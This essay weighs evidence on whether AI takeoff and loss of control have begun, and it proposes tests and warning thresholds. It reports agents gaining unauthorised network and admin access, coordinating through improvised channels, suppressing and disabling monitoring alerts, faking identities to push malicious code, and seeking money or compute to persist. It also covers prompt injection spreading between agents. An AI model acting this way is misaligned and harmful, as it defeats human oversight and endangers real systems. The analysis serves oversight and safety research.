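In November people blamed AI for a series of failures, though there was no evidence that AI was involved. Microsoft's email failed on Thursday 12 November. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration halted flights nationwide for nearly five hours, and airlines cancelled more than 18,000. JPMorgan Chase's banking services failed on Monday. On Tuesday Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency's classified internal network had outages.

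The companies and officials gave ordinary explanations. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* lists a network-capacity problem at Microsoft, a software bug at JPMorgan and a router installation at the aviation agency. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) reports that a contractor installed the router in El Dorado, Arkansas, and that a communications system then received about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. Investigators hadn't yet worked out exactly what caused those attempts.

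Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, offered a different cause on Fox News that Monday. "I believe that it's the SI," he said, meaning superintelligence. He was repeating an unnamed technology expert's theory and gave no technical evidence. He also said he was 98% certain that the failures weren't cyberattacks. Fortune reported his speculation as an admission in the headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*.

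A better argument for a common cause came from T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company called Guardrail. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), that coincidence across so many critical systems was "statistically improbable". That depends on how many systems there are. If 200 organisations are important enough for an outage to make national news, and each has one every two years on average, a typical week has about two outages, and the chance of at least one week with six or more in a given year is roughly even. With 100 organisations, the chance drops to 2 or 3%. Nobody knows the right number, so Marlin may be right, but the cluster alone doesn't establish a common cause. Reporters also look harder for outages once there have been a few.

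AI may still have played an indirect part. Senator Mark Warner argued that AI finds security flaws in huge numbers of systems at once, and that companies break things in the rush to fix them. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, likewise blamed patches and upgrades to old systems. If they are right, AI put pressure on the people who maintain these systems, but nobody lost control of an AI. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, thinks the outages were probably unconnected, although the weaknesses they exposed might be related.

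Sunnucks, in *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware*, quotes Bri Frost of the security firm Cloud Range, who points out that official denials usually come before anyone has finished investigating. The objection is fair, and it applies even more strongly to Mullin's theory.

### What developers changed after July

OpenAI paused the training of its most powerful models for two weeks in August because of the attack. *Is AI getting out of control?* (Chua, 2026) reports that the company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't met safety standards. OpenAI pledged tighter controls on agents, more isolated test environments and more resources for stepping in quickly (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Anthropic began checking its own models after OpenAI's announcement.

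On 16 November OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. California sued the same day. Legal pressure may have contributed to the plan, because Mills reports that the state had been investigating since September, though the suit itself can hardly have prompted it.

Of these steps, safeguards can achieve far more than a short pause. If time horizons double every four months, they lengthen by about 8% in two weeks, so even a complete two-week halt would achieve very little unless people used it to fix something. When OpenAI reran the July test with its ChatGPT set-up, break-ins fell more than a hundredfold, which is the best evidence that control can improve quickly. The drop also shows that much of the July failure came from OpenAI's decision to run capable agents without protections it already had.

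### What people noticed late

The alarm on 19 July was late even on the generous count, which puts the delay at 11 days. OpenAI dates the first unintended internet access to 26 May, 54 days before the alarm, and the first administrator-level access to its internal software service to 26 June.

Staff had seen warning signs and let the tests continue, so the delay was partly a failure to act, which better detection wouldn't have fixed. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs. The state also cites a claim by OpenAI that it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, but OpenAI's published account gives the company's own alarm a larger role.

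People can't watch this many agents directly. At one second each, reviewing the billion decisions that Anthropic's agents made in August would take about 1,700 people working full time. METR has testified to Congress that many companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI's AI monitor for its internal coding agents flagged misbehaviour within 30 minutes, so the technology for a much shorter $D$ existed before July.

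But an automated monitor helps only while it works. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both findings appear in the lawsuit, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026).

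For example, the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model since September, was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can catch a plan to deceive only if the plan is written there in a form the monitor can interpret. More capable models may also need to write down less of their reasoning to do the same task. If this continues, greater capability will lengthen $D$ as well as shorten $H$, and people will have to improve their monitoring just to keep $D$ from growing.

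Some attacks already leave defenders very little time to respond. In a November bulletin, which Sunnucks quotes, the FBI warned that criminals using an agent platform called ARTEX had in some cases gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. People were directing those attacks, so they were misuse rather than loss of control, but defenders would have the same few hours to respond if no one were directing the agent.

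In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the laboratories moved quickly to contain their agents after the summer, but that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with capability. The sequence of events since May supports that view better than the incident counts do.

### Whether warnings prompt correction in time

Optimists argue that early failures are small and teach people how to prevent larger ones. The changes that followed the July attack fit this argument. Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki have compared AI safeguards with the seat belts, traffic laws and better roads that made cars safe enough for everyone to use, and society developed those protections without having to ban cars.

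The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a seat belt designed for one year's car still worked in the next year's, while safeguards for agents may not carry over in this way. For example, the July rebuild erased the agents' first message board, but other agents soon made a new one. Amodei's forecast of a swarm that could take over the internet leaves little time for correction, though IBTimes UK reports that security experts doubt the forecast because the internet is fragmented and such a network would need a lot of resources. Even if Amodei is wrong, any correction still has to be finished before the next model makes it obsolete.

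METR wants independent researchers to trace the causes of serious incidents, with access to the models and their training data, and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. If the best models' time horizons double every four months, they would grow to about 1.7 times their initial length during a three-month investigation. The findings would still be useful, but they would describe an older model.

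Corrections can also cause new problems. OpenAI suspects that the agent wrote the email scripts because of training meant to make models resist prompt injection. Training models on the misbehaviour that monitors catch may also leave hidden misbehaviour in place, so that recorded incidents would fall while control got worse.

Suppose every new model brings six new kinds of failure and a company can fix one a month. If it releases a model every six months, it keeps up. If it releases one every three months, it has 12 unfixed kinds of failure after a year. Research feedback would shorten the interval between models, which is the main way a takeoff would threaten control.

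AI could also speed up safety research, since a company could assign far more agents to it than the nine in Anthropic's April experiment. If safety research accelerates as much as other AI research, people might keep control during a takeoff. METR's results give some reason to doubt that it will accelerate that much, because agents are improving fastest at work that a program can check, and no program can yet check whether a model is hiding something.

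## Which observations would separate the two readings

Both sides of the dispute can explain nearly everything described so far, so more evidence of the same kind won't settle it. An observation favors one reading only to the extent that it is more likely under that reading than under the other.

To apply that rule, we need testable versions of the two readings. "Early takeoff" here means that AI already drives much of the growth in agents' numbers or ability, so the growth should speed up. On the rival reading, people still drive the growth, and it continues only as fast as they can manage.

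### What a strange post is worth

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. With $E$ for the observation,

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{early takeoff})}{P(E \mid \text{rival reading})}$$

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose someone gives early takeoff a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then reads posts in which agents start a religion. The probability of such posts is 0.95 under early takeoff. It is 0.90 under the rival reading, because language models tend to write this sort of thing whenever people leave them to talk. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, so the person's belief in early takeoff rises from 10% to 10.5%.

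Suppose an observer who puts the probability of early takeoff at 10% learns of an event with a probability of 0.30 under early takeoff and 0.02 otherwise, perhaps that a group of agents has paid for its own computing for months. The event is 15 times as likely under early takeoff, so the observer's estimate rises to about 62%. If the event doesn't happen, the estimate falls only to 7.4%, so the fact that nobody has seen it yet is weak evidence against early takeoff.

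About 41 independent observations of the first kind would bring the belief up to 50%. Moltbook had far more strange posts than that, but they weren't independent. Many agents ran on the same model and followed the same checklist, so the hundredth post about machine consciousness added almost no evidence beyond the first.

Even decisive evidence is weaker if it could be faked. If there is a 20% chance that somebody would invent the story of the self-funding agents when none existed, a report of them has a probability of 0.44 under early takeoff and about 0.22 otherwise. Such a report raises the probability of early takeoff to only 18%, compared with 62% if the agents were confirmed to exist. The Moltbook story about a bot that locked out its owner was also unconfirmed.

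The facts sceptics favour are weak evidence in the same way. A new forum with hardly any moderation would probably fill up with spam whether or not takeoff had begun. If the probability of spam is 0.80 with takeoff under way and 0.95 without it, seeing spam lowers a 10% belief in takeoff to 8.6%. Most of what went viral on Moltbook, and most of what the debunkers found there, is too weak to settle whether takeoff has begun.

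### Seven tests

Better tests look for things that people would have to do under one reading and agents would do under the other.

| What is measured | Early takeoff predicts | The rival reading predicts | Seen so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that persist without an operator paying | Some earn or take enough to run for months | Agents stop when people stop paying | Attempts to get money or computing during tests |
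| $R$ outside tests | Above 1 for at least one line of agents | Close to zero | AISI had no evidence of spontaneous attempts by December 2025 |
| Coordination across different owners and models | Agents with different operators and developers work together unprompted | Coordination stays within one operator's agents | About 700 agents on two OpenAI models, all with one operator |
| Human-initiated share of activity | Falls as agents start work for themselves and one another | Stays near 100%, counting schedules that people set | Unsettled on Moltbook; no fully autonomous work in Anthropic's August index |
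| AI-attributable research speed-up | Grows with each model until progress feeds itself | Levels off when people or computing become the constraint | Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast, for reasons nobody has separated |
| Incident rate per agent-hour | Rises even when conditions stay the same | Stays flat or falls as safeguards improve | Rates per run from a few tests, but none per hour |
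| Time from misbehaviour to detection and shutdown | Lengthens relative to the time agents need to do harm | Shortens as monitoring improves | 11 days to the alarm in July; 30 minutes for one internal monitor |

Most of the data would have to come from companies.

| Test | Who could measure it | Data that are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Cloud and model providers | Which accounts have no person or company behind them |
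| $R$ outside tests | The same providers, with AISI | How many copies agents make, and how long each copy lasts |
| Coordination | Forums and model providers together | Records that link each message to an owner and a model |
| Human-initiated share | Developers of agent software such as OpenClaw | Logs of what started each run |
| Research speed-up | AI companies and evaluators inside them | Comparable projects that used older models |
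| Incident rate | AISI, METR and developers | Agent-hours, and a shared definition of an incident |
| Detection time | Developers and outside evaluators | When each incident began, and the incidents nobody noticed |

Research speed-up is the most direct test of takeoff. The last two tests bear more on loss of control than on takeoff, so a low incident rate would be reassuring about control but would provide almost no evidence about speed.

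An agent's failed attempt to get money is among the closest evidence on persistence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. To register there, the agent had to have an email address, and signing up for one called for a phone number. The agent tried to get money for a number, failed, and found a free email provider instead. An agent could also take computing without paying. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* mentions ROME, an Alibaba agent model that researchers in December 2025 found attempting to mine cryptocurrency and to open a connection that lets an outside server reach a machine behind a firewall. Taking resources during a task is still far from earning enough money to keep running.

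An agent could persist without copying a model by moving its memory and instruction files to a rented server, installing OpenClaw there and opening its own account with a model provider. In Moltbook's first week, somebody announced a service called Moltbunker that promised agents a way to clone themselves with no logs and no kill switch. The announcement doesn't show that any agent used it. A provider could stop such an agent by closing its account, but would first have to notice that no person was behind the account, and the table has no figure for accounts like that.

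On Moltbook, a single person was often responsible for apparent coordination between agents. Zhang and colleagues found signs of shared control, such as matching hours of activity or patterned names, in 3,734 agents, or 13.7% of their sample. One name had 141 numbered variants, which a researcher who saw only the usernames might count as 141 independent agents cooperating. AISI also reported "unexpected collaboration between the agents" in its July tests, but one operator ran those agents too. Cooperation between agents with different owners would be much stronger evidence, because they would have to find a common interest that nobody had built into their task.

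The human-initiated share depends on how far back one traces the cause. People launched every agent in OpenAI's July test, which makes the share 100% when counted by launches. But some of those agents got their work from other agents, so counting by jobs would give a lower figure. Logs should record both who launched each agent and who assigned each job.

Amodei (2026), an industry insider, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly this summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. If he is right about the cause, this is strong evidence for early takeoff, but the measurements support his claim about speed better than his claim about the cause. A company could test the cause by giving a random selection of its research projects last year's models, with the same staff and computing power as the rest, and comparing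 the results. No company has volunteered such a comparison, perhaps because it would set back the projects given old models.

### The same test on every model

Three of Anthropic's four disclosed incidents came from a known number of runs. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found that six were affected, or about one in 23,500. AISI's figure of 10 in 122 is about 1,900 times as high. The gap is mostly due to the set-ups, since AISI had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, rightly warns against treating the AISI result as a failure rate for commercial products.

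Running the same test on every new model would solve much of this problem, because the opportunities for misbehaviour would stay the same. Something close to this has already happened by accident. OpenAI disclosed that earlier models gave up when they met the same sandbox obstacle as the July agents. This is better evidence that agents have changed than any count of news reports, though the later agents may also have had bigger budgets.

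Such a test needs to be fairly large. If AISI's runs were independent, 10 in 122 is compatible with a true rate from about 4.5% to 14%. AISI would need about 250 runs of each model to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a doubling from 8% to 16%.

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue in *Scheming in the wild* that evaluations demonstrate behaviour that may never occur in real settings, so they search public posts for real cases. The Loss of Control Observatory found that the share of cases with more serious consequences rose over the summer. This share is more informative than the total number of cases, because an increase in the number of agents doesn't by itself change it. Publicity might still raise the share if it makes people more likely to report a serious case than a trivial one.

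Detection times have a worse problem, because an average over known incidents leaves out the ones that are still hidden and so makes detection look faster than it is. In late July, Anthropic's review found a breach that dated from April. The package that Mythos 5 uploaded was live for roughly an hour, and in that time it ran on 15 real systems. Drills would give a fairer figure. A few trusted staff could have an agent misbehave harmlessly, without telling the monitoring team, and time the response.

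### Warning levels and reporting rules

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) contains the most developed warning scheme. The scheme is based on a method intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks, which keeps a list of worrying behaviours separate from documented cases of them. The seven behaviours listed are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of a goal nobody intended, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour.

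The documented cases then determine the warning level. At Level 0 everything is normal, and at Level 1 the behaviours appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same behaviour. Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across different uses. Level 4 combines widespread incidents, three or more of the seven behaviours in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5 corrective measures no longer work.

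On 6 August the institute rated the summer's incidents at Level 2, but that rating is uncertain. In one AISI case, an agent invented identities to push malicious code into a public project. The institute found three of the seven behaviours in that case, and showing three is one of the marks of Level 4. Whether the case belongs at Level 4 depends on whether a level requires all of its marks or only some. The rating also came before the investigators' report on the Hugging Face attack, so it should be reassessed.

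The level can also rise simply because more agents are running, so a move from Level 2 to Level 3 wouldn't favour early takeoff over ordinary adoption.

A shared definition of an incident now exists, at least in the United States. On 16 October the civilian agencies NIST and CISA published voluntary practices for "control incidents" with the National Security Agency. Eurasia Review describes these as significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits of their task or of human oversight, without direction from an operator or attacker. The opinion piece recommends that organisations also report near misses, including the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. These reports would improve the counts, but the list omits how many hours similar agents ran without trouble.

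Some governments want test results to have legal force. In September the leaders of Finland and Norway announced a declaration that calls for mandatory testing before release and a legal ban on systems that fail safety and control benchmarks. None of these schemes sets a threshold for takeoff. The clearest threshold is still Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate that, for takeoff, each extra point on the Epoch index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

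### How Karpathy's list has fared

Karpathy wrote in January that people "may" see these effects and gave no dates or probabilities, so his list would be hard to prove wrong. It can still match events closely or loosely.

**Text that spreads between agents** has appeared, though mostly in a looser form than a virus. On Moltbook, somebody hid an instruction in a post telling agents to reply with the word "pineapple" and their username, to see which would obey. Zhang and colleagues classed 4.9% of the responses to attack posts as compliant. At that rate, a post asking readers to repost it would need more than 20 responders per copy to keep spreading. The July agents were easier to influence, though goals and plans spread among them rather than exact text.

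**Correlated, botnet-like activity** is his best prediction. Moltbook offered only weak support for it, but the July attack fits it well. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions and found that they had improvised a command channel out of public text-sharing and file-drop sites. Unlike bots in a botnet, though, these agents mostly persuaded each other instead of obeying a controller.

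The **odd attractor states** he predicted did turn up, but people already knew about them when he made the prediction. Words such as "consciousness" and "autonomy" appeared in 29.2% of the Moltbook posts that Zhang and colleagues studied. This shows that the agents shared a preoccupation, but agents running on the same model would share it from the start. Researchers would need long exchanges to see conversations drift towards a subject, and Moltbook had few.

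Hundreds of the July agents spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist, which is a fair example of delusion if the word covers any stubborn false belief. On Moltbook, one agent described a conversation with its owner that the owner said never took place. The evidence of delusions in people is anecdotal. Peter Steinberger, who wrote OpenClaw, said during the first week that the messages he was getting had convinced him that AI psychosis was real.

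Karpathy was largely right about agent networks, especially on the point where sceptics thought he was most overexcited. We can infer much less about takeoff from his success, because someone who holds the rival reading would also expect agents to copy each other's mistakes. If these effects had a probability of 0.90 under early takeoff and 0.70 otherwise, seeing them would raise a 10% belief in early takeoff to 12.5%.

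### When Amodei's forecast falls due

Amodei's forecast of an internet-wide botnet is more useful because it gives a time frame of six to twelve months. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reported the essay on the day it appeared, 12 September 2026, so the forecast window runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027.

It is less clear what would show that Amodei was wrong. He wrote that a swarm "could be capable" of the takeover, with damage of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. If the internet still works in September 2027, that wouldn't refute him, because the capability might exist without anyone having released it. As the claim stands, only a catastrophe would settle the matter quickly, by showing that he was right.

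A test in a sealed network could disprove the forecast. Evaluators would build a network of many kinds of machine, with people defending it, and release a swarm of the best available models with their safeguards off. After a while they would end the original runs, as happened to many of the agents on 12 July. If, by 12 September 2027, no swarm can hold even a small part of the network for a week after that, the forecast was wrong. If one holds most of the network, the forecaster was right, or nearly right, about the capability. If a swarm takes over many thousands of poorly protected machines but loses the rest, his claim about "the entire internet" was wrong, though his worry was still justified.

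Amodei assumed that AI would keep improving at an accelerating rate, but the same essay asks companies to slow down. If they do, and no such swarm appears, he could say that the slowdown worked. It would be fairer to agree in advance to treat the forecast as void in that case than to count it as right or wrong.

Even clearly detecting such a swarm would be evidence mainly about loss of control, since people could build one by improving models at the pace of the last two years.

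### When proof comes too late

A serious objection to all this testing is that the decisive evidence may arrive too late for anyone to use. An agent population with $R$ above 1 outside tests would be excellent evidence, but it would also be the disaster the tests were meant to warn about. Cotra isn't sure that people will get another warning as clear as July's, since later swarms could hide their activity better and companies could hide the problem with superficial fixes.

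The worked example shows how many takeoffs a person could miss by waiting. In it, ten of 100 situations that look alike are early takeoffs. Someone who waits for the decisive event will see it in three of those ten and in about two of the other 90. Most of their alarms are right, but they miss seven takeoffs. Someone who acts on strange posts catches nine or ten takeoffs but also raises 81 false alarms.

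Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* argues for acting before there is proof, as people insure their houses against floods that may never come. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. Both are reasonable arguments for preparing. But a homeowner knows the premium and has records of past floods, while nobody knows what a long halt to AI development would cost or how much harm it would prevent.

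Weak signals can also lead people to look for the wrong cause. If officials had acted on Mullin's theory about the November outages, they would have looked for a rogue superintelligence when the aviation agency's problem came from a newly installed router. Amodei, who now wants a slower pace, thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones. He also knows that delay can do harm, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

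How much evidence is enough therefore depends on the measure. If a measure costs $C$ and would prevent a share $e$ of a loss $L$, it is worth taking when the probability of that loss is above

$$p^* = \frac{C}{eL}$$

If the potential loss is $500 billion, which is in the range Amodei mentions, a measure that costs $1 billion and prevents a tenth of the loss is worthwhile when the probability of the loss is above 2%. A measure that costs $100 billion and prevents half of it is worthwhile only above 40%. These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out harms that money could not repair, which would lower both thresholds.

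Easy precautions can be taken before the dispute is settled. Hindustan Times reports that several American banks are restricting what their agents can access and reviewing how to stop them. In June, India's central bank published draft guidance that would have banks classify models by their autonomy and keep a way to switch them off. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators the same access as employees would also be fairly easy to carry out, and it would provide much of the missing data on research speed-up, incident rates and detection times.

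For expensive measures, companies and governments could agree on a trigger beforehand and set it low enough that the agents could still be stopped. For example, a company might promise to stop deploying a model if its agents reached an $R$ of 0.5 in a sealed test. Some of those stops would be unnecessary, but a company that waited for an $R$ of 1 on the open internet would be trying to stop agents that could already replace every copy it removed.
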